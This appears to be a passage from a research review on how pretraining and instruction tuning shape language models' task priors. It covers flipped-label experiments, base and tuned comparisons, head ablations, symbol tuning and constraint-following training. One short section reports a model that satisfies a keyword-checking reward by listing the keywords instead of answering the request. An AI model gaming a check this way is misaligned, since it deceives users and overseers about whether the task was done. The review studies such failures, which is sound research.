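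### Conditions that nobody states

Reasoning is harder when the prompt never mentions the condition that matters. Suppose someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 500 prompts built around such conflicts into the Heuristic Override Benchmark and tested 14 models on them. When the hidden condition applied, the models were right 84.2% of the time on average, but only 61.5% when the condition was that an object had to be at the destination, as in the car wash example.

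A correct answer doesn't prove that a model thought of the condition, because a model that always recommends driving would also be right. Li and colleagues therefore rewrote the prompts to remove the condition, for instance by sending the person to the car wash for a gift card. Accuracy fell for 11 of the 14 models and averaged 73.9% across all 14. Some of the correct answers apparently came from a different default, a preference for the cautious option.

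But the rewrites changed more than the condition, and the language model grader could see the original condition, which may have biased it against correct answers. Li and colleagues built a stricter set of 100 pairs, CORE-100, in which the two versions differ by at most a few words, such as "lamp" in place of "couch". Human raters confirmed that each edit reverses which choice is better. The table shows how often four of the ten models chose the cautious option at their default reasoning settings.

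| Model | Condition applies | Condition removed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a condition, but it applied one in 18% of the cases where none existed. GPT-5.4 still has trouble with the car-wash problem, choosing the cautious option in only 47% of samples when an object had to be at the destination.

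Asking four models to think step by step made no real difference, changing the gap between the two columns by at most 1.3 points. One of them, DeepSeek R1, already reasons before every answer, so its result shows only whether extra encouragement helps. A different prompt told models to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable. This introduced a condition of its own, and DeepSeek R1 then chose the cautious option 31 points more often in cases where the original question had no condition.

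### Which habits reasoning exposes and which it reinforces

These results conflict less once we consider where in the response the habit appears. If it affects the final answer and the request is explicit, reasoning has a good chance of exposing the habit. For example, a model asked for the opposite of a text's sentiment can write the true label, its usual answer, as an intermediate step and then reverse it. Farajidizaji and Raina measured failure rates on doubled sums with reasoning switched off, so those rates may be a poor guide to how a model performs when it can write out its steps.

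A habit in the method is different, because it operates in the reasoning itself. When a puzzle looks like the Fibonacci rabbit problem, the model is likely to start on a Fibonacci solution in its first paragraphs, and each paragraph of that solution makes the next more likely. The altered condition appears only once, in the prompt, while the familiar working runs for pages. This would explain how Qwen3-32B could take in a puzzle's condition in 96% of runs and still get most of them wrong. It also fits the Qwen3 thinking models' poor results on the *Inverse IFEval* questions that have no correct option.

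Long reasoning and long answers cause many of the failures to follow instructions about commas and word limits, which belong to neither kind of habit. Repeating the instruction or checking a draft prevents some of these failures.

When a condition is unstated, reasoning can help only if it happens to bring that condition up, and current evidence can't show how often it does. Fascendini and colleagues tested their riddles on models without thinking enabled, and Li and colleagues ran CORE-100 only with default settings. Running the riddles and CORE-100 on the same 2026 models, with thinking on and off, would show whether newer reasoning training has weakened the habits that Jang and colleagues found in models from 2025.

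## How much comes from pretraining and how much from instruction tuning

A tuned model's habit may come from pretraining, since web pages of exam questions could teach a model to expect the correct option. Researchers have to compare a tuned model with its base model to find out what tuning added.

Instructions are a poor way to test how much of a prior comes from pretraining. If a base model gives the correct answer to a multiple-choice question when told to answer incorrectly, it may have a strong task prior, or it may not have processed the sentence as a request. Demonstrations avoid this problem because a base model can pick up a task from examples alone. Older base models are also better suited to this test, since many recent ones were trained on instruction data before the official tuning stage.

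### Flipped and meaningless labels

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues used prompts with 16 examples per category to teach models an unusual labeling. In the main test, they flipped every label, so positive film reviews were labeled "negative" and negative ones "positive". The model then labeled a new item. The six datasets each had two categories and included film reviews, financial news and hate speech.

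Wei and colleagues scored the answers against the true labels, so a low score means that the model followed the flipped labels in the demonstrations. A model that scores 90% with correct demonstrations would score 10% if it reversed every answer, and would stay at 90% if the flipped labels had no effect.

When labels were flipped, small base models barely changed their answers. The largest GPT-3 model's accuracy dropped only to about 50%, the level of guessing. The accuracy of PaLM, a family of base models from Google, fell as low as 31%, so it gave the flipped label about 69% of the time. The accuracy of Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, never fell below chance, even with every label flipped.

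Wei and colleagues tested whether tuning had caused this by making the models worse at learning from demonstrations. They used neutral labels such as "foo" and "bar", and tuning improved the models' performance. The 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM scored 9.6 points higher than the PaLM model of the same size and nearly matched a PaLM model almost eight times as large.

So the tuned models were better at learning a labeling from examples but worse at adopting one that contradicted the usual meaning of the words. In the earlier notation, tuning seems to have raised P(t | x) for the usual labeling by more than it improved the models' use of the evidence. Wei and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, though they left open whether tuning had strengthened the models' associations or made them rely on those associations more.

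The tuning data plausibly explains this. Flan-PaLM trained on benchmark tasks phrased as instructions, with demonstrations in some of the prompts and ordinary words as labels. The demonstrations always agreed with the ordinary meanings of the labels, just as the examples in the earlier case all shared the four-option layout. This suggests that different labels in the tuning data might have had a different effect, the idea behind a later method called symbol tuning.

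Not all post-training has this result. The strongest InstructGPT model in the experiment went from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones, so it followed the flipped labels more often than PaLM did. Wei and colleagues rightly left InstructGPT out of their comparison of base and tuned models because they couldn't establish that it differed from GPT-3 only in its tuning. But the result does show that a model can still reverse familiar labels after post-training.

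The experiment is good evidence that one kind of tuning strengthened one kind of prior. It also shows that pretraining had created the prior, since small base models kept giving the usual labels without any tuning. The models date from 2022 or earlier, and the published averages over six datasets could hide large differences between tasks, as GPT-4's average did in the test that instructed models to flip the labels.

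### Newer and smaller models

Krishna Kumar (2025) tested the same idea in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, using eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters and up to eight demonstrations. The paper's main conclusion, that models of this size cannot override the meanings of labels, rests largely on the semantic override rate, which was zero in every condition.

The rate must be zero because it counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped label, which always differ. The accuracy scores are informative, and they include one base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and its tuned version. The table gives the accuracy of these two models in percent with eight demonstrations, scored against the true labels.

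| Dataset | Base, correct labels | Tuned, correct labels | Base, flipped labels | Tuned, flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 91.9 | 92.5 | 37.4 | 47.4 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 92.2 | 93.7 | 41.1 | 48.4 |
| ETHOS (hate speech) | 75.2 | 66.8 | 34.6 | 53.7 |
| QQP (same meaning or not) | 77.3 | 78.4 | 60.1 | 71.6 |
| MRPC (same meaning or not) | 71.1 | 64.6 | 54.4 | 44.7 |
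| MNLI (does one sentence follow) | 71.3 | 77.6 | 57.4 | 58.9 |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow) | 70.4 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 53.9 |
| AG News (topic) | 87.9 | 85.6 | 38.0 | 43.9 |
| Mean | 79.7 | 79.3 | 47.2 | 52.8 |

MNLI, SNLI and AG News have more than two categories, so their labels moved one place around a cycle instead of swapping.

On SST-2, the base model gave the flipped label in about 63% of its usable answers. This contradicts the claim that small models can't flip labels at all, though the reversal was far from complete. Accuracy was still falling steeply as demonstrations were added, from 66.4% with four to 37.4% with eight, and Wei and colleagues used 32 demonstrations for each two-category task.

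With correct labels, the base and tuned models were almost equal on average. With flipped labels, the tuned model's answers matched the true labels more often, by 5.6 points on average. It scored higher on six of the eight datasets, but on MRPC the base model scored nearly 10 points higher. The average effect is in the same direction as the PaLM result but much smaller, and one pair of models can't show whether it is typical.

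The prompts are another complication, because each began with an instruction such as "Classify the sentiment of the following review as POS or NEG", which the flipped demonstrations then contradicted. A tuned model that kept the ordinary labels may have been obeying the instruction, as tuning is supposed to make it do. Wei and colleagues used a plain format of inputs and outputs, which largely avoids this problem.

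### Learning to follow instructions from responses alone

Tuning can strengthen a prior, but that doesn't mean it creates most of a tuned model's behavior. Some experiments suggest that a base model has already learned which responses go with which instructions and needs very little further training to respond accordingly.

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, removed the instructions from LIMA, a tuning set of 1,030 instructions with responses. They trained with the usual loss on the response, but the prompt x contained only the template, with an empty user message. This training can teach a model what good responses look like, but not which instruction each response answers.

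They then gave the model ordinary requests and had another language model compare its responses with those of a model tuned on the full LIMA examples. A 50% win rate would mean the two were equally good. They also tried tuning on a single narrow task, such as writing a poem for a given title. The table shows the win rates.

| Training data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 2.4% | 4.7% |
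| LIMA responses without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Models trained on responses alone performed close to those trained on instructions and responses together. Hewitt and colleagues checked whether the responses revealed the instructions by restating them. Slightly under 10% of LIMA responses began by restating the instruction, and removing these restatements made almost no difference to OLMo's result. Replacing the role names "user" and "assistant" with "A" and "B" lowered Llama's win rate only to 41.8%.

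A separate test supports the idea that the pairing of instructions with responses comes from pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues compared the probability a model gave to an instruction's own response with the probability it gave to a response taken from another instruction. The right response was more probable 80.4% of the time in the Llama base model and 77.4% of the time in the tuned model. But the base model gives other text, such as further questions, a higher probability than either response.

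The models tuned on one task are more relevant to task priors, and the habit they learned in tuning didn't take over every prompt. A model trained only to write poems answered a question about the names of US states in prose, and such models would also write a recipe when asked for one. Hewitt and colleagues found that the model tuned on school mathematics used the training format for requests resembling its training problems but departed from it for most others.

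Even so, traces of the training format remained. The mathematics solutions used for tuning all ended with four hash signs and a number, and the tuned model added this ending to answers unrelated to mathematics. The chess model wrote chess games in reply to almost everything. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this was partly because the opening moves are predictable, which fits the earlier account of how tuning ties responses to formats.

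To show how simple the change from base to tuned model can be, Hewitt and colleagues also wrote one by hand. They multiplied the base model's probability for each next token by a second probability from a set of rules:

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

Here w is the next token, x is the text so far, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rules gradually raise the probability of ending the response, penalize tokens that have already appeared, and adjust 15 particular tokens by fixed amounts. None of them depends on what the user asked. With these rules, the Llama base model's win rate rose from 2.4% to 24.4%. The responses were coherent but often weak, so the rules can't replace tuning. But the results show that a base model can produce recognizable answers without learning anything about particular instructions.

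Hewitt and colleagues chose OLMo partly because its developers had not deliberately included instruction data in its pretraining. The researchers had no such assurance for Llama 2. The two models gave similar results, so hidden instruction data is less likely to be the full explanation, although ordinary web pages also contain questions with answers.

These tests all used requests that called for a normal response, so they show that pretraining can supply the link between an instruction and its usual response, but they don't measure what happens when an instruction asks for something else. The models trained on responses alone are well suited to testing this, because their tuning never paired a four-option question with a correct letter and so could not have taught them to connect the two. If they ignored an instruction to answer incorrectly as often as fully tuned models do, the habit would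 probably come from pretraining, whereas following it more often would point to the pairs in the tuning data.

### How many tokens tuning changes

A tuned model's responses also consist mostly of tokens that its base model would have chosen. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) measured this by having a tuned model answer 1,000 requests with greedy decoding. At each position, they gave the base model the same request and the response so far, then checked how it ranked the tuned model's next token.

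Lin and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version. The base model ranked the chat model's chosen token first at 77.7% of positions and among the top three at 92.2%. They called positions where the token fell outside the top three shifted. In three pairs of models, the shifted tokens were typically words that set the tone or organize the answer, such as "However", "Here" and "Thank", along with words used in refusals. Names and facts were mostly tokens that the base model also ranked first. The base and chat models agreed more as a response went on.

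Lin and colleagues then got similar behavior without any tuning. They gave base models a prompt with general guidance and as few as three demonstrations written in the style of a polite, well-organized assistant. With this prompt, the base models matched or beat tuned models such as Mistral-7B-Instruct in an evaluation on 1,000 requests. A few examples can therefore bring out much of an assistant's usual style in a base model.

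But the number of shifted tokens is a poor measure of how much each one matters. The base model predicted each token from the tuned model's preceding words, which may already have determined what kind of response to write. Suppose a tuned model is asked to translate a question into German but starts answering it in English. The base model will probably predict the rest of the answer well, so even if tuning caused the mistake, the method could register a shift in only the first few tokens.

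The response to a multiple-choice question may be a single letter. A prior that changes this letter changes the whole answer, yet it would barely affect an average over thousands of words of advice and explanation. Hewitt and colleagues make a similar point with chess, where a weak program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves and the other 5% could still be very hard to get right. The comparison of tokens shows that tuning leaves most of a long response unchanged, but this doesn't establish that tuning has no effect on the choice of task.

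### The same attention heads with different weights

Researchers can also compare the internals of the two models, such as the attention heads in each layer. To learn what a head does, they often ablate it, which means replacing its output with zeros or its average value, and see how the model's answers change. Ablating other heads chosen at random shows whether any damage of that size would have had the same effect.

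Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, applied this to prompts that contradict a fact the model knows. One prompt states that the capital of Russia is Tokyo, then repeats the start of the sentence. The model can complete it with "Tokyo", from the prompt, or "Moscow", from memory. They compared three base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their tuned versions, using 764 prompts for two of the pairs and 870 for the third. Another version of the prompts put the false claim in a longer passage with supporting details. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

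| Model | Short claim, base | Short claim, tuned | Passage, base | Passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

After tuning, all three models followed the short false claim 41 to 50 percentage points less often. With the passage, tuning made almost no difference. Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning made the models less likely to accept a bare contradiction, but that a fluent text could still easily sway them.

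However, the passage also differs from the short claim in that it repeats the false answer three to five times and ends with a question and a space for the answer, like a reading test. The tuned models may therefore follow the passage partly because of a task prior for such tests. Adding the same question to the short claim would show how much the layout matters.

To compare the models' internal workings, Pandere and colleagues scored each head by how much a small change in its output would move the model between the two answers. They then compared the ten most important heads in each base model with the ten in its tuned version, measuring overlap as the number of heads in both lists divided by the number in either. On the short claims, the overlap for all three pairs was between 0.67 (eight shared heads, or 8/12) and 0.82 (nine shared heads, or 9/11).

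Ablation confirmed that these heads affect the answer. Removing the five heads that most favored the prompt lowered the base models' rate of false answers by 31 to 83 percentage points, while removing random heads from the same part of the network changed it by 3 points or less on average. In the tuned models, the rate fell by only 10 to 34 points, but it was much lower to begin with. As a share of the starting rate, the drops were similar before and after tuning, at 46% and 38% for Llama and 95% and 92% for Gemma.

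Pandere and colleagues call the result gating, meaning that tuning turned existing components up or down rather than building new ones. The evidence supports this more clearly for the heads than for the connections between them, where the overlap was 0.61 for Llama, 0.54 for Gemma and 0.39 for Qwen. Pretraining apparently built most of the components, and tuning changed the balance between them. But a small change in that balance can have a large effect on behavior, so a high overlap doesn't mean that tuning contributed little.

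This choice also differs from the kind that a task prior influences. Whether a model writes "Moscow" or "Tokyo", its task is to complete a sentence about a capital, and the conflict is over where to get the answer. A model could correctly reject a false claim about Russia and still fail to give a wrong answer when the user asks for one. The heads that settle the first conflict may have no role in the second, and Pandere and colleagues did not test prompts with atypical instructions.

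### Less copying after tuning

Copying could also explain the results on short claims. The prompt about Russia ends by repeating the words that came just before "Tokyo", so a model that tends to complete a repeated sentence the same way will write "Tokyo" whatever it has learned about Russia. Tuning may have weakened this tendency.

In *Automatic or Controlled?*, Ren and Wang (2026) studied the effect of repetition in 15 models. The models labeled nouns such as "tiger" and "bus" as living or nonliving. Each target word appeared four times among other words, with the earlier labels still in the prompt. They measured how much the difference in log probability between the right and wrong labels (right minus wrong) rose from the word's first appearance to its fourth.

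Repetition raised the log odds of the right label by 6.89 in the Llama-3-8B base model and by 2.05 in the tuned version. With natural logarithms, those increases multiply the odds by almost 1,000 and about eight, respectively. All seven base models benefited strongly from repetition, however many other words came between the appearances. Most of the eight tuned models benefited less, and two did worse on the fourth appearance than on the first.

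Ren and Wang then ablated the ten heads whose attention to earlier appearances best predicted the effect. The gain in the Llama base model fell from 6.89 to 2.62, while ablating random heads left it at 6.12. In the tuned model, the same ablation lowered the gain only from 2.05 to 1.97. By contrast, the heads Pandere and colleagues studied kept a similar share of their influence after tuning. Tuning may affect heads involved in copying differently from those that weigh the prompt against memory.

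The prompts may be partly responsible. Ren and Wang put the tuned models' prompts in a chat template and left the base models' prompts plain, so their comparison mixes the effects of tuning and format. Pandere and colleagues gave both versions the same tokens with no template, which isolates the change in the parameters but tests the tuned models in a format that chatbot users never see. Running each tuned model with and without its template would separate the two effects.

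A stronger prior for the ordinary labels explains Flan-PaLM's resistance to flipped labels better than any tendency of tuned models to copy less. A model that copied less should also have had trouble with the labels "foo" and "bar", which can only be learned from the demonstrations, but Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM on those.

### Where the network changes

Other comparisons cover the whole network instead of a few heads. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception*, compared the base model LLaMA with two tuned versions, Alpaca and Vicuna. They recorded attention within a sentence with and without a request in front of it, such as "Please translate this sentence into German:". As a control, they used a prefix of five random words.

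On plain sentences, attention usually differed no more between the base and tuned models than between two releases of Vicuna. Adding a request changed attention in all the models, including the base model, so some sensitivity to instructions existed before tuning. In the base model, this change faded in the deeper layers, which are closer to the output. In the tuned models it grew there, but adding random words instead did not produce this growth. Attention patterns alone can't show what a model does with the information, but the result suggests that tuning extended an existing response to instructions.

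Wu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, also looked for the parts of a network that tuning changes. According to Ren and Wang's account of the findings, attention heads became better at picking up relationships involving an instruction's verb, and the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, shifted toward the kinds of task users ask for. Pandere and colleagues add that most of the change was in the lower and middle layers.

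Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared the activations, the numbers that each layer passes on, of the Gemma-2-9B base model and its tuned version. They gave both models the same set of texts. For each text, they found the ten others with the most similar activations at a given layer, and checked how many of the ten the two models had in common. Corresponding layers agreed well at every depth on ordinary web text, but the later layers agreed much less on prompts from IFEval.

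Both results can be true. The two teams measured different things in different models, and training may adjust the parameters of early layers while the effects grow in later ones. Wolfram and Schein also found that the effect of tuning depended on the input. The tuned model processed a news article much as the base model did, and differed mainly on the kind of prompt that tuning was meant to change. This fits Hewitt and colleagues' observation that the mathematics format appeared in full only for requests that resembled the training problems. Wolfram and Schein's finding can't establish whether the tuned model was responding to the meaning of the instruction or to its familiar form, since the IFEval prompts have both.

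The flipped labels provide the most direct evidence that tuning strengthens a prior, but Wei and colleagues taught the unusual task with demonstrations. The failures described earlier mostly involve instructions, which models may handle differently. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) identified the 20 attention heads that contribute most when a task comes from demonstrations and the 20 that contribute most when it comes from an instruction. The two lists shared seven heads in one pair of base and tuned Llama models and only four in another pair.

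Post-training also affected the two lists differently. In the base models, the heads specific to instructions were on average several layers deeper than those for demonstrations. In the tuned models, the two groups were at almost the same depth, and the heads for demonstrations showed no sign of change. A model's difficulty with flipped demonstrations is therefore only indirect evidence about how it would treat an instruction to flip the labels. Giving a base model and its tuned version the same unusual labeling, once through demonstrations and once through an instruction, would show whether tuning strengthens the prior equally in both cases.

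## Weakening these priors, and deciding which to keep

In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) tried to restore Flan-PaLM's ability to follow flipped labels, which it had lost in instruction tuning. Their method, symbol tuning, changes the labels in the training data.

### Labels without meanings

They took 22 classification datasets, deleted the instructions and replaced the label words with arbitrary symbols from a pool of about 30,000 integers, letter combinations and words. A prompt might show some film reviews marked "foo" and others marked "bar", then ask for the label of a new review. Each prompt had 2 to 10 demonstrations per category, and the model could work out the labeling only from these.

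The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of three Flan-PaLM models before and after symbol tuning. Neither stage of tuning used the 11 test datasets. Guessing would score 42.4%. All the prompts contained demonstrations.

| Model | Instruction, ordinary labels | No instruction, ordinary labels | Instruction, arbitrary labels | No instruction, arbitrary labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 63.9 → 57.6 | 61.6 → 54.3 | 42.4 → 58.2 | 44.2 → 52.8 |
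| 62B | 74.3 → 75.5 | 70.0 → 70.8 | 57.0 → 71.4 | 50.5 → 60.3 |
| 540B | 82.2 → 84.4 | 77.4 → 78.8 | 70.7 → 80.0 | 58.1 → 63.6 |

Every model improved by at least 5 points with arbitrary labels. With ordinary labels, the two larger models improved slightly, but the smallest lost 6 to 7 points, apparently because it had become worse at using the meanings of the label words.

Symbol tuning also helped with flipped labels, although the training data contained none. On the six datasets with two categories, accuracy scored against the flipped labels rose by 26.5 points in the smallest model and by about 34 in the other two. Accuracy was above chance on three of the datasets, but the average was not significantly better than guessing. The symbol-tuned models did about as well as the original PaLM models, or better, so the method seems mostly to have removed what instruction tuning had added.

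The extra training takes little compute. Most of the change came within one or two thousand steps, whereas instruction tuning had taken 40,000 steps for the smallest model and 21,000 for the largest. A thousand steps of the extra training took 16 minutes on 64 of Google's TPU chips for the smallest model and six hours on 512 chips for the largest.

Wei and colleagues also mixed symbol-tuning data with ordinary instruction data. Making symbol data about 16% of the mix was enough to improve results with arbitrary labels, but models kept getting better at following flipped labels as that share grew. A developer who wants a model to override familiar labels therefore has to give up some ordinary examples, and small models may then lose accuracy on ordinary requests.

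Symbol tuning teaches a model to read demonstrations. Its training prompts contain no instructions, so it gives no direct practice with a request such as "choose an incorrect option". Lin and colleagues gave the moves in Sokoban random names and listed them in the prompt. This applies the same idea to the instruction, because the model has to use the words listed there.

### Learning the format outside the model

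Training on a single task can also make a model answer everything in that task's format. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, call this format specialization. They tuned mT5, a 13-billion-parameter model from Google, to decide whether one sentence follows from another and answer "True" or "False". After 300 steps of this training, 90% of its answers to trivia questions, each given with one demonstration, were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, more than 99% of its outputs on a translation task were too.

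The loss on such a dataset has two parts:

−ln p(right label) = −ln p("True" or "False") − ln p(right label | "True" or "False")

The first part is the loss on the format and the second is the loss on the content. Suppose the model initially gives "True" and "False" a combined probability of 1%, split evenly. The format loss is then 4.61 nats and the content loss is 0.69. The model should learn the format first, because every training example pushes it toward using one of the two words, while the pushes toward "True" and "False" largely cancel until it can tell which inputs go with which word.

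Wang and colleagues checked this by shuffling the labels, which left only the format to learn. They compared the gradients on the shuffled and real data. At the start of training, the two gradients pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity close to 1. After 400 steps, the similarity had dropped to about 0.2.

Their remedy has two stages. First they freeze the model and train only a soft prompt, the same kind of extra vectors that Sun and colleagues used to make a model treat paraphrases alike. Then they freeze the soft prompt and train the model with it attached. The soft prompt already makes the model write "True" or "False", so the format adds little to the loss and causes little change in the model's own parameters. Afterwards, they remove the soft prompt for any task with a different format.

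The table compares the results with ordinary tuning. All tests except the first used one demonstration.

| Test | Before tuning | Ordinary tuning | Two-stage tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tuned task (accuracy) | 47.7 | 92.1 | 92.8 |
| Similar task in the same format (accuracy) | 46.4 | 73.2 | 66.1 |
| Trivia questions (exact match) | 17.6 | 0.2 | 17.6 |
| News summaries (Rouge-2) | 6.4 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
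| English to German (BLEU) | 4.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

Two-stage tuning matched ordinary tuning on the trained task and kept most of what ordinary tuning destroyed. The order of the stages was essential. When Wang and colleagues trained the soft prompt and the model together, the trivia score fell to 0.8, and a fixed random soft prompt did no better. Two-stage tuning still caused some forgetting. In another run, on English–French translation, it raised the English–German score from 4.0 to 15.5 but lowered the news summary score from 6.4 to 1.5.

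Two-stage tuning needs an extra training stage and a stored soft prompt for each format, and somebody has to decide when to attach the prompt. That decision is easy for a translation system but much harder for a chatbot. An instruction to choose a wrong option calls for a single letter, just as the standard instruction does, so a rule based on format would attach the same soft prompt to both. The method can keep a format from spreading to other tasks, but it has no obvious way to separate two tasks that share a format. Wang and colleagues did not test any model above 15 billion parameters.

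### Changing the words of the instructions

Another approach is to change the instructions in the tuning data. The results of Suzuki, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Superfluous Instruction*, suggest which words need attention, although they did not retrain any models. They added a harmless phrase, "without generating unrelated text", to the test instructions for three models tuned on FLAN. They then replaced "unrelated" with similar words and "text" with eight nouns characteristic of FLAN's templates, such as "questions", "summaries" and "hypotheses".

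FLAN-UL2, which has 20 billion parameters, scored 53.1% on MMLU with the normal instruction. Varying the word "unrelated" lowered the score to 48.8% on average, while varying "text" lowered it to 33.3%. The noun "questions" caused the largest drop, 35.1 points, to about 18%. That is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model must often have written something other than an option. These format errors probably account for much of the loss.

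Nouns that are rare in the templates mostly did less harm. "Messages" lowered FLAN-UL2's score by only 0.6 points. "Definitions" lowered it by 9.3 points despite a low importance score, but Suzuki and colleagues point out that the word is common in a later version of FLAN's templates. Yet "answers", which is highly characteristic of the templates, lowered the score by only 1.2 points. None of the changes had much effect on the MMLU score of the smallest model, which has 3 billion parameters. The team proposes replacing characteristic words during tuning but leaves testing this to future work.

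In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) combined three instruction collections, about 123,000 examples in total. They damaged the instructions in six ways, including deleting, shuffling, replacing and misspelling words, but left the responses unchanged. They tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on versions with 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the instructions damaged, then tested them on clean and damaged benchmark instructions.

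Most gains were small. When all the MMLU instructions were noisy, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 72.8% after noisy tuning and 71.4% after clean tuning. One of the largest gains was on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, where the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 54.8% on noisy instructions after noisy tuning and 50.6% after clean tuning. The untuned base model had scored 54.9%, so clean tuning had made the model more sensitive to noise, and noisy tuning only avoided this.

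The mathematics results can't be right as described. The same Qwen model's score on GSM8K fell from 80.6% to 12.6% with a quarter of the instructions damaged, but was 44.6% with all of them damaged. Even if the model had failed every damaged problem, its answers to the intact ones should have kept the score near 60%.

Training on noisy instructions takes no extra compute and rarely hurts results on clean benchmarks, but it may strengthen task priors. When Alajrami and colleagues tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on instructions with all their words shuffled, it scored 62.3% on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 60.9% after tuning on the original instructions. They suggest that models can infer the task largely from the input. If so, damaging the instructions makes the input relatively more informative about the task. By the redundancy argument, the model should then cope well with typos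 but be less sensitive to a word like "incorrectly". None of their tests included an atypical instruction, so this remains a prediction.

### Rewarding new constraints

Noisy instructions leave the tasks unchanged. Pyatkin and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to train models to follow unusual requests. They wrote 29 new types of constraint, each with a program to check it, and added the 25 types from IFEval. They attached up to five or six constraints to ordinary prompts, and the reward depended only on whether the response met them. Training for 2,000 steps took about a day on eight GPUs.

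This training produced the Tülu 3 model's large gain on IFBench mentioned earlier. Since IFBench uses constraint types absent from training, the gain isn't just memorization. It was much larger on constraints about words, where scores rose from 7.0 to 48.1, than on counting constraints, where they rose from 45.3 to 53.1.

*VerIF* (2025) found similar transfer from just five broad types of constraint. It used programs to check exact constraints and a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model to judge others, such as style. Scores improved on most constraint types in IFEval, including some absent from training. Without the reasoning model's judgments, the IFEval score was 74.7 instead of 84.5. Running a large judge on every training response takes more compute, but it extends the method to instructions that no program can check.

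The starting model also made a difference. After Pyatkin and colleagues' training, the Qwen2.5-7B base model scored 53.7 on IFBench, against 45.9 for the instruction-tuned version. They credit the base model's higher score to its learning to reason before answering during this training, though habits from earlier tuning could also have held the tuned version back.

The main drawback is that a model may put the constraints ahead of the request. In one example, a user asked what price cut would maximize a flower shop's profit and required certain keywords in the answer. The model just repeated the keywords, and a program that checks for keywords would accept that answer.

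Pyatkin and colleagues tried to prevent such answers by adding a second score from a model trained to predict which responses people prefer. If V is the reward for the constraints and S is this preference score, the final reward F is

- V + 1 if V is positive and S is above 7
- V − 0.5 if V is positive and S is 7 or below
- V if V is zero or less

With V = 1, a good answer therefore earns 2, and a useless list of keywords earns 0.5. Adding the second score raised the AlpacaEval score from 21.3 to 31.6, close to its level before the constraint training. But it also lowered the IFBench score from 44.6 to 30, which erased most of the gain from that training. The run lasted 1,100 steps, and a longer one might have balanced the two benchmarks better. The trade-off may also be partly inherent, because a model that predicts people's preferences tends to favor the conventions that an unusual instruction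 asks the response to break.

### Correcting the output without retraining

Users and developers can also try to weaken a prior when the model runs. Jang and colleagues, for example, gave hints to a reasoning model. Alajrami and colleagues cite another method, instructive decoding (Kim and colleagues, 2024), which contrasts the model's predictions under the real instruction with its predictions under a deliberately corrupted one and requires no further training.

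A simple variant shows why this could work on task priors. Run the model once with the instruction and once without it, and score each possible token by

s(y) = ln P(y | x, i) − α ln P(y | x)

The second term subtracts part of what the input makes likely by itself, and α sets how much. In the earlier example, the instruction to answer incorrectly still left B 12 times as likely as each wrong letter. Without any instruction, the prior of 200 to 1 would make B 600 times as likely. With α = 0.5, the ratio becomes 12/√600, or about 0.49, so each wrong letter now scores higher than B. Under an instruction to answer correctly, the ratio would be at least 600/√600, or about 24, so B would still score highest.

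This variant runs the model twice for every token, which roughly doubles the computation. It also penalizes everything the input makes likely, including correct spelling and relevant facts, so a large α would damage ordinary text. It can only amplify an existing response to the instruction. If the model's outputs are alike for "incorrectly" and "correctly", subtracting the same prior from both leaves them alike.

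The 2026 training methods described earlier, from Liu and colleagues and from Yakovleva and colleagues, both use examples in which the model's habit conflicts with the instruction. Neither team tested its method on requests for wrong answers, so their gains can't be compared with the failure rates that Farajidizaji and Raina measured.

### Questions with no right option

All these remedies rest on the assumption that following the instruction is right. Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) scored models on the opposite assumption in *Wait, that's not an option*. In one question, they ask the model for 0 + 0, offer only 1 and 4, and tell it to respond solely with A or B. The model succeeds if it points out that neither option is right or answers 0.

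Each question had three versions. The first included a warning that the answer might not be among the options, the second had no added comment, and the third included an instruction to choose an option even if both were wrong. The table shows the success rates on simple addition, in percent.

| Model | Warned | No comment | Told to choose anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 49.0 | 40.9 | 33.6 |
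| Qwen2.5-7B, tuned | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
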